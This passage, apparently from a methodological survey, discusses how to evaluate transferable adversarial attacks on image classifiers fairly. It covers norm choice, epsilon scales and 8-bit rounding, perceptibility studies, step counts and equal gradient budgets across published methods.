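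NAA was the best addition to I-FGSM on average under both norms, although FIA beat it when the surrogate was ResNet-50 or VGG-19. SGM, PNA and SE remained useful additions to the strongest combination under l2. MoreBayesian, which fine-tunes the surrogate into a range of plausible models, remained the best way to retrain a surrogate for that combination.

Other rankings changed between the two norms. With plain I-FGSM, the transformer attack SE helped slightly under l-infinity on all four surrogates that support it, but under l2 it did worse than the plain attack on all four. With ViT-B, for example, target accuracy under l2 was 93.67% with SE and 91.21% without it. LinBP was slightly better than the plain attack under l-infinity and slightly worse under l2. ILA++ improved the strongest combination by about a point under l-infinity and weakened it by five under l2. The best single option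 under l-infinity was SE with DeiT-B as the surrogate, while under l2 it was PNA with the same surrogate (29.33%).

One of the changes in ranking that Li and colleagues report is probably not due to the norm. With plain I-FGSM, the best retrained ResNet-50 surrogate under l-infinity came from RFA, which uses adversarial training. It gave a target accuracy of 47.49%, against 48.55% for DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that attacks push images away from the distribution of clean ones. Under l2, DRA gave the lower accuracy, 64.29% against 67.24%. But DRA also gave the lower accuracy under l-infinity when the limit was 16/255, 13.43% against 15.18%. The order of these two methods evidently depends on the size of the budget too, so the l2 result alone can't show that the norm affects it.

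Momentum is the clearest case where the norm seems to matter. MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum, which means that it steps along a running sum of past gradients instead of the latest one. Under l-infinity this lowered average target accuracy from 91.58% to 87.64%. Under l2, in a separate set of runs, the figures were 92.31% without momentum and 92.34% with it, so the gain had disappeared. (Plain I-FGSM scored 92.61% in the other set of l2 results, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little here.)

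Dong and colleagues' translation-invariant attack shows a milder version of the same problem. It blurs the gradient before each step, which approximates averaging the gradients of slightly shifted copies of the image. The attack used four surrogates together against eight defended models. Blurring raised FGSM's average success rate from 21% to 36% under l-infinity, but only from 21% to 22% under l2. It raised the average for a stronger iterative attack, which also transformed its input at random, from 62% to 82% under l-infinity and from 50% to 62% under l2. Blurring helped in all four cases, but a reader who saw only the l-infinity results would have overestimated how much it helps FGSM under l2.

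In some papers, attacks rank in the same order under both norms. *Towards more transferable adversarial attack in black-box manner* (2025) reports that its two new attacks ranked first and second against purification defences, in the same order under l-infinity and l2.

Comparing success rates directly between norms is much less useful. *Attack-Centric Approach for Evaluating Transferability of Adversarial Samples in Machine Learning Models* (2021) found that l-infinity examples transferred better than l2 ones between small, older networks. But many of the l-infinity examples were less similar to the original images, so larger changes may explain at least part of their advantage.

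### Why l-infinity attacks differ in l2 size

Two attacks with the same l-infinity limit can change an image by very different total amounts. FGSM takes a single step that moves nearly every pixel value by the full ε. I-FGSM moves every value at each step, but a value whose gradient keeps changing sign goes back and forth and may end up close to where it started. Adding momentum reduces these reversals.

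In *Measuring the Transferability of ℓ∞ Attacks by the ℓ2 Norm*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2021) measured how much each attack changed the image by the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the l2 norm divided by √d, where d is the number of values in the image. With an l-infinity limit of 16/255, the RMS change was typically about 7/255 for PGD and 12/255 for its momentum variants. For FGSM, it was close to the maximum of 16/255. This larger change is one possible explanation for FGSM's surprising lead over I-FGSM on some targets.

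Chen and colleagues tested whether l2 size affects transfer by comparing seven optimisers on four surrogates and nine targets, always within 16/255. When they ran every attack to the same loss on the surrogate, the optimisers that made larger l2 changes generally transferred better. They then added a term to the loss that rewarded a larger l2 change. Transfer improved in every case, although the attacks still stopped at the same cross-entropy loss. When they instead stopped each attack at an RMS change of about 15/255, almost all the optimisers had similar success rates.

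The second experiment is good evidence that l2 size matters in itself. The third is weaker evidence than it looks, because an RMS change of 15/255 under a limit of 16/255 means that nearly every pixel value must change by close to the limit, which leaves the optimisers little room to differ. The experiments also compared only optimisers, not techniques that transform the input or alter the surrogate.

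Those other techniques can improve transfer while barely increasing the l2 norm. Zhao and colleagues tested DI, which randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 16/255, DI fooled DenseNet-121 on 99.0% of images, compared with 79.6% for PGD, and its perturbations were only about 1% larger in l2 norm. Larger perturbations therefore explain only part of the progress in transfer attacks.

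### Does a shared norm make attacks equally visible?

Papers often fix one l-infinity limit for all attacks on the assumption that this makes them equally hard to see. Zhao and colleagues tested the assumption on PGD and 23 transfer attacks, using five measures of image similarity:

- PSNR is the mean squared change on a logarithmic scale. For pixel values from 0 to 1, the l2 norm is approximately √d · 10^(−PSNR/20).
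- SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure. It is 1 for identical images.
- ΔE measures the difference in colour.
- LPIPS compares the features that a neural network computes from the two images. Lower means more similar.
- FID compares the features of a whole set of adversarial images with those of the clean set. Lower means more similar, but it does not measure how visible the change is in any one image.

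The table gives results for five of the attacks at 16/255, with the l2 norm calculated from PSNR for 224 by 224 images. MI is PGD with momentum, GAPF is the generator-network attack, and RFA here uses a surrogate trained to resist l-infinity attacks.

| Attack | Approximate l2 | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Success on DenseNet-121 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.2 | 0.714 | 0.175 | 33.8 | 79.6 |
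| DI | 15.5 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 66.1 | 99.0 |
| MI | 22.2 | 0.576 | 0.290 | 47.6 | 85.7 |
| RFA | 23.0 | 0.751 | 0.226 | 60.3 | 77.7 |
| GAPF | 20.8 | 0.641 | 0.250 | 215.2 | 99.6 |

Almost all of the transfer attacks scored worse than PGD on these measures, by very different amounts. The measures can also rank attacks differently. RFA has the best SSIM in the table but the largest l2 norm, probably because its perturbations are smooth and leave the structure of the image intact. The pattern was similar at 8/255, where PGD's l2 norm was about 8, well below the permitted 12.2.

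Similarity measures are only a substitute for human judgement, so Zhao and colleagues also ran a user study. They applied all 24 attacks to ten images and made every possible pair of attacked versions of each image, including pairs from the same attack, for a total of 3,000 pairs. Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples chose the higher-quality image in each pair or called the two similar. Images from attacks that use a generator network were rated worst. The study is good evidence that attacks within the same perturbation limit can look different, but it is small. The students also compared attacked images only with one another, so the study can't establish whether an ordinary viewer would notice that any of them had been altered.

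Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) used a more rigorous design in *SCOOTER*. They collected ratings from 346 online participants who had passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each participant rated 50 real images and 50 adversarial ones, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real". To call an attack imperceptible, the researchers required statistical evidence that the average ratings of real and adversarial images differed by less than 0.2. A conventional test that found no difference would not be enough, since a small study can easily miss one.

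All six attacks in the study failed this requirement. They were unrestricted attacks, which recolour an image or alter it with a diffusion model and are not bounded by a pixel norm, so the result does not directly apply to images within 8/255. The same procedure would work for norm-bounded attacks. A paper that calls its perturbations invisible needs evidence of this kind, because a small epsilon makes invisibility more plausible but does not demonstrate it.

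### Which norm to report

One norm is enough when the question specifies it. An evaluator checking a published l-infinity result, or testing a defence claimed to be robust within an l-infinity limit, should use that norm and state the conclusion for that norm only. For a first ImageNet comparison, l-infinity is more practical because more published results use it.

A general claim that one attack transfers better than another, or that one model is more robust, should be tested under both norms. Testing both is especially important when a new technique changes how the perturbation spreads over the image, as momentum and gradient blurring do. Each norm needs its own step size, tuning and table of results. An average of the two sets of scores would depend on two arbitrary perturbation budgets.

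Even an evaluation that uses only l-infinity should report the l2 norm of each attack's final perturbations, averaged over the test set. This takes almost no computation and lets readers see whether a more successful attack also made a larger overall change. If it did, its higher success rate is still valid because it stayed within the stated limit, but it is unclear whether the new technique found a better direction or only used more of the allowed perturbation.

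To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues recommend holding the l2 norm equal as well. An attack can meet both limits by clipping each entry of the perturbation to [-ε, ε] and then, if the l2 norm is still too large, scaling the whole perturbation down. Scaling down only shrinks entries, so the perturbation stays within the l-infinity limit. The l2 cap should be well below ε√d, or the attacks will again have little room to differ. For 224 by 224 images at 8/255, a cap of about 8 would leave PGD nearly unchanged and remove the extra l2 size of the momentum attacks.

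## Setting epsilon, and what 0.05 means

Doubling epsilon can raise a transfer success rate more than switching to a better attack does, so a success rate means very little without its epsilon. Guo and colleagues' 2020 paper on linear backpropagation (LinBP) attacked ImageNet models from a ResNet-50 surrogate. Plain PGD succeeded on 59.5% of images at an epsilon of 16/255, while PGD with LinBP, a much stronger method, succeeded on 55.9% at 8/255.

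### The common values on one scale

Some papers give the l-infinity limit as a decimal, some as a fraction of 255, and some as a bare number of pixel levels, such as "ε = 16". The table puts the common values on one scale.

| Epsilon as written | Pixel levels out of 255 | On the 0 to 1 scale | Relative to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.100 | 3.19 |
| 16/255 | 16 | 0.063 | 2.00 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 0.050 | 1.59 |
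| 8/255 | 8 | 0.031 | 1.00 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 0.030 | 0.96 |
| 4/255 | 4 | 0.016 | 0.50 |

A limit of 0.05 is stricter than 0.1 and 16/255 but looser than 8/255. All else being equal, succeeding on 60% of images at 0.05 is therefore more impressive than doing so at 16/255 but less impressive than doing so at 8/255.

These conversions assume that epsilon applies to pixel values between 0 and 1. Many ImageNet networks first subtract a mean from each value and divide by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If an evaluator applies a limit of 0.05 after that step, the limit on the original scale is 0.05 × 0.225, or about 0.011, which is less than 3/255. For a network whose inputs run from −1 to 1, the same mistake halves the limit. Huang, Katsman and colleagues (2019) note that earlier versions of *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* included results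 with incorrect normalisation, an error of the same general kind.

### Where the values come from

The popularity of 16/255 goes back to a competition that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine-learning conference. The organisers ran every team's attack against every team's defence on 5,000 secret images (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, 2018). According to *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which introduced MI-FGSM and describes the entries that won both attack contests, the organisers could set epsilon anywhere from 4 to 16 levels. The winning targeted attack used different surrogates below 8 levels. *CAAD 2018* (2018) gives the same range in its account of competition rules, and adds that the organisers chose a whole number at test time and wanted the distortions to be imperceptible.

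Although 16 was the top of a range, it soon became the usual value. The team that won the defence contest trained its denoiser on 14 kinds of attack, all at 16 (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017). *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) calls 16/255 the "competition distortion bound". Wang and colleagues still used it in their 2026 benchmark, following common practice.

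The decimal values come mainly from papers on intermediate-level attacks. Huang and colleagues introduced ILA, the forerunner of ILA++, and used 0.06 when they compared it with rival attacks on ImageNet. Li, Guo and Chen (2020) tested 0.1, 0.05 and 0.03 in *Yet Another Intermediate-Level Attack*. Guo and colleagues used the same three values for LinBP, for consistency with the ILA work, and added results at 16/255, 8/255 and 4/255 for comparison with other papers.

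Some of the same researchers later switched to whole pixel levels. The 2022 paper by Guo and colleagues on intermediate-level attacks includes 4/255, and *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) used 8/255 on ImageNet and 4/255 on CIFAR-10. Query-based attacks have also used 0.05, including the one in *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018), which set it as the l-infinity limit on ImageNet. An evaluator needs 0.05, a round number, mainly to compare results with papers that use it.

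### Saving 12.75 levels as 8-bit pixels

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an epsilon of 0.05 allows a change of up to 12.75 levels. If the clean value is 100, the attack may move it to any value between 87.25 and 112.75. Rounding to the nearest level stores these extremes as 87 and 113, both 13 levels from the clean value. The change in the saved image is then 13/255, or 0.051, which exceeds the limit. Truncation, which drops the fraction, stores 87 and 112, so the value can rise by only 12 levels but can still fall by 13. To stay within the limit, an evaluator has to cap the change at 12 levels, or 0.047.

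| Epsilon | Exact levels | Largest change after rounding | Largest whole number of levels within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 25 or 26, depending on the rounding rule | 25 |
| 0.05 | 12.75 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.03 | 7.65 | 8 | 7 |

Rounding to whole pixel levels turns an epsilon of 0.03 (7.65/255) into 8/255, and this may have affected the LinBP results. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, PGD's average success rate was 29.78% at 0.03 and 29.92% at 8/255. With LinBP added, the rates were 55.91% and 55.92%. Between 4/255 and 8/255, each extra level raised the success rate by about 4 points for PGD and 8 for PGD with LinBP, so the rates at 0.03 should have been roughly 1.5 and 3 points lower than at 8/255. Rounding the images before testing would explain why they were almost the same.

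At 0.05, using a cap of 12 levels instead of rounding up to 13 probably changes the results of the same two attacks by three to five points. That is larger than many of the gaps between published methods, so results from two groups that both report "ε = 0.05" are comparable only if both groups handled the fraction in the same way.

Skipping the 8-bit step would avoid the problem but make the test less realistic. In their 2020 paper, Li and colleagues considered 8-bit images more realistic than 32-bit floating-point ones, and Wang and colleagues recommend saving adversarial examples as PNG or JPG files before testing them. PNG is safer because it keeps every stored value. JPEG compression changes the values again, which can weaken the perturbation or push it past epsilon. Rounding matters most for attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works, and Kurakin and colleagues note that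 it can sometimes make them fail completely.

Resizing a photograph produces fractional pixel values. If the attack starts from those, rounding can push the difference between the clean and attacked images past epsilon, even when epsilon is a whole number of pixel levels, such as 8/255. The evaluator should therefore round the resized clean image to 8 bits before attacking it. After saving both images, the evaluator should reload them and check the largest difference between them.

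### How epsilon changes a ranking

Guo and colleagues compared five attacks at the three decimal values of epsilon. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, 300 steps of I-FGSM and 5,000 ImageNet images that every target model classified correctly. The targets were Inception v3, DenseNet, MobileNet v2, PNASNet and SENet. TAP enlarges the difference between clean and adversarial features at many layers of the surrogate. ILA takes a finished adversarial example and pushes its features further in the same direction at one layer. The table gives average transfer success rates (%).

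| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 63.08 | 38.64 | 22.18 |
| I-FGSM with SGM | 81.40 | 52.12 | 32.03 |
| I-FGSM with TAP | 94.09 | 64.12 | 33.78 |
| I-FGSM with ILA | 93.16 | 67.76 | 40.98 |
| I-FGSM with LinBP | 96.89 | 75.53 | 46.24 |

LinBP is the best attack at every epsilon and plain I-FGSM is the worst, but the ranking of TAP and ILA depends on epsilon. TAP leads ILA by 0.9 points at 0.1, while ILA leads by 3.6 points at 0.05 and by 7.2 at 0.03.

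The result at 0.1 shows a ceiling effect. When several attacks succeed on nearly all images, their scores can't differ much. On DenseNet and MobileNet v2, TAP and ILA both exceed 97% at 0.1 and differ by less than a point. Almost two thirds of TAP's average lead comes from a single target, Inception v3. At 0.03, ILA leads on all five targets, by between 3 and 10 points. An evaluator who tested only at 0.1 would find the two attacks nearly equal, with TAP slightly ahead, and would miss ILA's advantage at the smaller epsilon.

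The ceiling on success rates can narrow a gap between two attacks but can't reverse it by itself, so TAP must also gain more than ILA from a larger budget. Near the ceiling, failure rates are more informative than success rates and help to separate these two effects. At 0.1, LinBP leads ILA by only 3.7 points, but it fails on 3.1% of images and ILA on 6.8%, so it leaves fewer than half as many images correctly classified. At 0.05, its lead is larger, at 7.8 points, but it leaves about three quarters as many images correctly classified as ILA does.

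A high epsilon can hide an improvement. Across ten ImageNet targets, the method that Li and colleagues proposed in 2020 beat ILA by 4.0 percentage points at an epsilon of 0.03 (60.42% against 56.45%), by 1.9 at 0.05 and by only 0.2 at 0.1.

Rankings can also change well below the ceiling. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and PGD as the base attack, LinBP beat ILA at 16/255 (87.32% to 78.96%) but lost to it at 4/255 (19.90% to 22.96%), where ILA was ahead on all five targets. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, single-step FGSM did worse than I-FGSM at 0.1 (55.96% against 63.08%) and at 0.05 (36.09% against 38.64%), but better at 0.03 (26.24% against 22.18%). A claim that one attack transfers better than another therefore applies only to the epsilons tested.

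### The 2026 case for smaller limits

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (July 2026) argues that the usual test is too permissive because a perturbation at 16/255 may damage an image so much that many classifiers fail, even if they share no weakness. The paper proposes untargeted attacks at 4/255 as the main test and targeted attacks at 16/255 as a second one. General damage is unlikely to produce the particular wrong label that a targeted attack needs.

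The researchers ran PGD and six recent transfer attacks from a standard ResNet-50 against ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B, using 500 images that all the models classified correctly. The table gives average success rates (%) on the three targets.

| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FAP | 17.1 | 5.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
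| P2FA | 30.2 | 5.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| AWT | 50.2 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 | 0.3 |

OPS, which transforms the input image before computing each gradient, was the best attack throughout, but its untargeted success fell from 71.9% to 14.3%. It still succeeded on 96.4% of images against its own surrogate at 4/255, so the optimisation had not failed. MEF, AWT and BFA ranked in the opposite order at the smaller limit, but their scores are close and 500 images may be too few to separate them.

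Targeted transfer at 4/255 shows a floor effect. Six of the seven attacks scored zero, and the 0.3% for OPS comes from four images on one target. When every attack scores about zero, the test can't rank them, even though the best may be much better than the worst. The paper calls this setting overly strict and does not recommend it as a main test. Guo and colleagues found the same effect in 2020 with ten times as many images. Targeted LinBP succeeded on about three of 5,000 images per target at 4/255, and ILA on about one.

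Targeted attacks at 16/255 can be much more informative, provided the attack reliably reaches its chosen label on the surrogate. In the same 2020 experiments from ResNet-50, LinBP averaged 6.74% and ILA 0.47%, a far clearer separation than their untargeted scores of 89.75% and 72.43%. From Inception v3, however, both methods scored below 0.5% on the target models, and neither reached the chosen label on more than 5% of images even on the surrogate. Similarly, AWT in the 2026 table reached its chosen label on only 13.6% of images on ResNet-50, so its score of zero is weak evidence about transfer.

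The number of steps probably matters here too. The 2026 study lists 10 steps for its classifier attacks, including targeted ones, whereas Wang and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 300. Their benchmark also used a limit of 16/255 and ResNet-50 as the source model. In it, the Everywhere attack, which spreads the target class over many regions of the image, reached the chosen label on 23.0% of images on ViT and 54.7% on Swin. Near-zero targeted transfer at 16/255 is therefore specific to particular attacks and settings, and does not show that targeted transfer is impossible at that limit.

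### Do large limits measure damage or shared weaknesses?

The fall from 71.9% to 14.3% does not show whether the larger perturbations worked by damaging the image or by exploiting weaknesses that the models share. Success would fall in either case. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 16/255, so the best possible attack cannot get stronger as the limit shrinks.

The PGD results count against the simplest version of the damage argument, which is that any distortion within the limit is enough to break these networks. PGD could also change every pixel value by up to 16/255, but it fooled the three targets on only 6.2% of images. This is only rough evidence, because attacks with the same l-infinity limit can differ widely in l2 size and visible quality, as the previous section showed, so OPS may damage images in ways that PGD does not.

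The paper's other evidence is PGD's 78.5% from the robust Swin-B surrogate. The researchers take this as a sign that the usual test overestimates transfer. We would also expect this result if a robust surrogate leads the attack to patterns that many models rely on, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

A given success rate at 4/255 is stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the same rate at 16/255, because image damage is a less plausible explanation for the errors when the images have changed so little. Failure at 4/255 is much less informative, since the models may share a weakness that takes a larger perturbation to exploit.

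There are also practical reasons to keep 16/255. Most of the published results that an evaluator will want to compare with use it, including those for the more than one hundred attacks that Wang and colleagues review and test. Testing only at smaller limits can also hide most of the differences between attacks. On ViT-B, six of the seven attacks in the 2026 study scored between 1.2% and 3.0% at 4/255 (6 to 15 images out of 500), but between 3.0% and 39.2% at 16/255.

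The random-noise control suggested earlier for commercial services also tests the damage explanation directly. For each clean image x, the evaluator computes

x_noise = Clip( x + ε · s )

where each entry of s is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and Clip keeps the values between 0 and 1. The noisy image then goes through the same saving, preprocessing and scoring as the adversarial one. This noise uses the whole l-infinity allowance, so before clipping its l2 norm is as large as that of any attack with the same epsilon. Uniform noise between −ε and ε is a gentler control, with an l2 norm only about 58% as large.

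The useful number is the attack's success rate on the images that the target still classifies correctly after noise is added. Suppose an attack fools the target on 360 of 500 images, or 72%, and noise fools it on 20, of which 18 are among the 360. The attack then succeeds on 342 of the other 480 images, or 71%, so general damage to the images explains little of its score. If noise instead fooled the target on 300 images, 280 of them among the 360, the attack would succeed on only 80 of the other 200, or 40%, and the original 72% would be a poor measure of transfer.

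Independent noise can be too weak a control because it varies from pixel to pixel, so resizing partly averages it away. Many transfer attacks produce smoother patterns that survive resizing. A stricter control adds the perturbation computed for one image to an image of a different class. This preserves the perturbation's size and texture but removes its fit to the image. Evaluators using this control may attribute too many errors to image damage, because some perturbations exploit weaknesses that a classifier shows on many images. If an attack causes clearly more errors than both controls, and people can still name the object in the attacked images, there is little evidence that damage explains the errors.

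### Choosing values and reporting a curve

For ImageNet, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 are sensible choices. They are whole pixel levels, they cover the range used in the 2017 competition, and 16/255 allows comparison with most earlier work. The evaluator should choose one as the main value before running the test, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever makes a favoured attack look best. For comparing strong attacks, 8/255 is a reasonable default. At that value, with ResNet-50 as the source model, PGD, ILA and LinBP had average success rates of 30%, 42% and 56%, well away from both 0% and 100%.

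Smaller images may need a smaller epsilon. On CIFAR-10, with a VGG-19 surrogate, ILA and LinBP reached success rates of 94.75% and 97.94% at 16/255, but only 40.75% and 46.42% at 4/255.

No single epsilon will suit every target. At 8/255, Li and colleagues found in 2023 that I-FGSM from ResNet-50 succeeded on 49.2% of images on DenseNet-121 but on only 3.8% to 5.2% on four vision transformers. An average over such targets can be mid-range even when success rates on half of the models are near zero. A short pilot on the tuning models will reveal this problem. If all the attacks score below about 10% or above about 90% on a model, another epsilon will separate them better.

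An evaluator should include a limit of 0.05 only to compare results with papers that used it, and then has to run the attack at 0.05 because interpolation is unreliable. For LinBP from ResNet-50, with PGD as the base attack, linear interpolation between the results at 8/255 and 16/255 gives 76.0% at 0.05, but the measured rate was 82.3%. Finished perturbations also can't be shrunk from 16/255 to 4/255 and treated as a 4/255 attack, because the attack would have taken a different path under the smaller limit. Each epsilon therefore needs a fresh run.

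The best way to present the results is a curve of success rate against epsilon for each attack, with the random-noise rate on the same axes. If the test uses only clean-correct images, every curve starts at zero. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) condenses an accuracy curve into one number, the area under it up to a chosen maximum. On CIFAR-10 and a second dataset it uses two maxima: 16 levels, because it considers larger perturbations visible, and 30, because beyond that it considers the class severely altered. The same calculation works for success rates, and dividing the area by the maximum epsilon E gives an average success rate:

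average success up to E = (area under the success curve from 0 to E) / E

The next table applies this to the 2020 results from the Inception v3 surrogate, with linear interpolation between the measured points. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Average up to 8/255 | Average up to 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 12.07 | 24.18 | 44.11 | 12.1 | 23.1 |
| PGD with ILA | 22.96 | 49.12 | 78.96 | 23.8 | 43.9 |
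| PGD with LinBP | 19.90 | 51.40 | 87.32 | 22.8 | 46.1 |

For LinBP up to 16/255, for instance, the three parts of the area are 4 × (0 + 19.90)/2 = 39.8, 4 × (19.90 + 51.40)/2 = 142.6 and 8 × (51.40 + 87.32)/2 = 554.9. They add up to 737.3, and dividing by 16 gives 46.1%. Three quarters of that area lies between 8/255 and 16/255, so the average depends mostly on the largest perturbations.

The maximum epsilon also determines which attack has the higher average success rate. ILA does when the average runs up to 8/255, and LinBP does when it runs up to 16/255, because their curves cross. A paper can report an average alongside the curve if it states the maximum, but it also has to report the success rate at each epsilon for every target, and the rounding rule used to save the images.

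## Running the attacks on equal terms

Attack settings can change a success rate as much as epsilon does. Three papers attacked Inception v3 from ResNet-50 at 16/255 with nearly the same method, but their success rates were very different. For PGD, *Skip Connections Matter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reported 22.80% and the LinBP paper (Guo and colleagues, 2020) reported 48.46%. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues reported 17.7% for I-FGSM. The table lists the settings used for each figure.

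| Setting | PGD, 22.80% | PGD, 48.46% | I-FGSM, 17.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 10 | 300 in the paper's main ImageNet experiments | 10 |
| Step size | 2/255 | 1/255 | 1.6/255 |
| Randomness | Results varied over five seeds | New randomness at every step | None |
| Test images | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Choice of images | Correct on all eight surrogates | Correct on all target models | A fixed public set |
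| Image size | 224 by 224, enlarged to 299 by 299 for the target | Each target's official preprocessing | 224 by 224 |

The networks may also differ. Guo and colleagues used a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of 76.15%. Wang and colleagues recommend newer public weights trained with stronger data augmentation, and describe them as more robust.

The highest and lowest rates are almost 31 points apart. Only controlled runs that change one setting at a time could show how much each contributes to that gap, but other results in the same papers offer some clues. FGSM takes a single step, so the number of steps can't affect it. Interpolating between Guo and colleagues' results at 0.05 and 0.1 gives FGSM a success rate of roughly 36% at 16/255, close to the 32.8% that Wang and colleagues measured. The same interpolation for I-FGSM gives about 34%, about twice Wang and colleagues' 17.7%. This suggests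 that the number of steps matters more than the images or weights. Randomness probably matters too. At 0.05, Guo and colleagues' I-FGSM succeeded on 27.78% of images, while their PGD, which adds randomness, succeeded on 38.68%.

The choice of software can also change these settings without the evaluator noticing. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, ran nominally the same MI-FGSM attack, from the same surrogate to Swin-B, in two public attack libraries. It succeeded on 68.6% of images with one library and 42.2% with the other. The libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and preprocessing.

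### Steps and convergence

Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting transfer success against the number of steps for every attack. They did this for MI-FGSM and two other momentum attacks, NI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, which also compute the next gradient at a point further along the current direction. All three converged within ten steps, and running them for longer sometimes made transfer worse. Zhao and colleagues call this overfitting, because the perturbation increasingly fits the surrogate at the expense of other models. The ranking also changed, with NI-FGSM ahead of MI-FGSM only in the early steps.

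Attacks in the other categories needed more than ten steps to converge, so Zhao and colleagues gave them 50. Limiting every attack to ten steps therefore favours momentum attacks, while allowing several hundred may put them at a disadvantage. The best stopping point also depends on whether the attack is targeted. In targeted attacks, PI-FGSM eventually reached an average success rate of 9.4%, while MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM never exceeded 3% and still overfitted.

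Step size complicates the comparison. With ten steps of 1.6/255 from a clean start, a pixel changes by the full 16/255 allowed only if its gradient has the same sign at every step. With 300 steps of 1/255, it can change direction many times and still reach that limit. If an evaluator doubles the number of steps and halves the step size, any difference in the results can't be attributed to either change alone.

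With a fixed step size, the evaluator can get the whole curve from one long run by saving the images after, say, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and testing each set. A step size of ε/T requires a separate run for each value of T. Either way, the evaluator should choose the stopping point by success on the tuning targets rather than on the surrogate, because an attack can fool the surrogate on nearly every image and still transfer poorly, as I-FGSM did.

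### Equal gradient budgets

Two attacks with the same number of steps can require very different amounts of computation. Most of the cost comes from computing gradients, so the natural unit is

gradients per image = steps × copies per step × surrogate models

where "copies" are the altered versions of the image whose gradients the attack averages before each step. Variance tuning (VT), the technique in VMI-FGSM, computes 20 gradients per step. Over 100 steps that makes 2,000 gradients per image, compared with 100 for MI-FGSM.

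Even one extra gradient step can reverse a ranking. Guo and colleagues compared single-step versions of LinBP and ILA on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.05. ILA actually took two steps, because it starts from a finished FGSM example. Its average success rate was 70.94%, compared with 69.83% for LinBP. When LinBP also took two steps, its average rose to 74.44%.

Li and colleagues tested whether VT and two other compute-heavy methods, IR and TAIG, work because of their central ideas or because they average gradients. For each method, they built a baseline with the same kind of augmentation and the same number of gradients, but without the central idea. The VT baseline averages gradients over copies of the image with random noise added, the IR baseline drops random patches of the perturbation, and the TAIG baseline scales the image and adds noise. All three baselines were stronger attacks than the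 corresponding methods, as they reduced average target accuracy further.

The formula for VT helps to explain this result. At an image x, it computes a correction

V(x) = (average gradient over random points near x) − (gradient at x)

and then steps along the gradient plus V. If both gradients come from the same image, the gradient at x cancels out and leaves the average over noisy copies, which is the baseline. If the correction comes from the previous step, the cancellation is only approximate, but the two attacks should still behave much alike.

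Zhao and colleagues found a similar problem among attacks that transform the input. When they transferred attacks from Inception v3 to ResNet-50, VT succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, while DI, the older method of random resizing and padding, succeeded on 65.38% with one copy. With 20 copies, DI reached 76.46%, about eight points more than VT. With equal numbers of copies, DI beat all the later attacks of this kind they tested.

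The number of copies each attack uses may be why two large benchmarks disagree about DI and Admix, which mixes in a small part of another image. When transferring from ResNet-50 to Inception v3, Zhao and colleagues gave both attacks five copies, and DI did better, by 69.8% to 53.4%. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, Admix did better, by 67.7% to 57.1%. Admix as published uses several copies and DI only one. But Zhao and colleagues also ran more steps and tested only each attack's core technique, without the others that its inventors had combined with it.

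Attacks with the same gradient budget can divide it differently between steps and copies of the image. A budget of 200 gradients allows 200 steps with one copy or 10 steps with 20 copies each. Momentum attacks converge early, and extra steps may be useless to them, so a fair comparison must let the baseline use its gradients on copies instead. Plain MI-FGSM would gain nothing from this because its copies would all be identical. The baseline therefore needs some random augmentation.

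The formula leaves out one-time training. Some methods retrain the surrogate or train a network to generate perturbations, and then need few gradients per image. Evaluators should report this training time and any extra data separately, because the training time per image depends on how many images the attacker perturbs.

### Choosing the base attack

Many new methods are additions to an existing optimiser, called the base attack, so their measured benefit depends on which base attack is used. Guo and colleagues added LinBP to four base attacks at an epsilon of 0.05, with a ResNet-50 surrogate. It raised average success by 3 percentage points with FGSM, 28 with DI, 32 with PGD and 37 with plain I-FGSM.

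Li and colleagues looked for a stronger base by testing combinations of standard techniques on all ten TA-Bench surrogates. The best was UN-DP-DI²-TI-PI-FGSM, the "strong combination" of earlier sections. Its name lists its parts:

- UN adds uniform random noise to the image.
- DP drops random patches of the perturbation.
- DI² randomly resizes and pads the image.
- TI shifts the image. Li and colleagues shifted it directly, which worked better than the usual shortcut of blurring the gradient.
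- PI-FGSM is the momentum method that looks ahead along the last gradient. (Wang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated patch-wise attack.)

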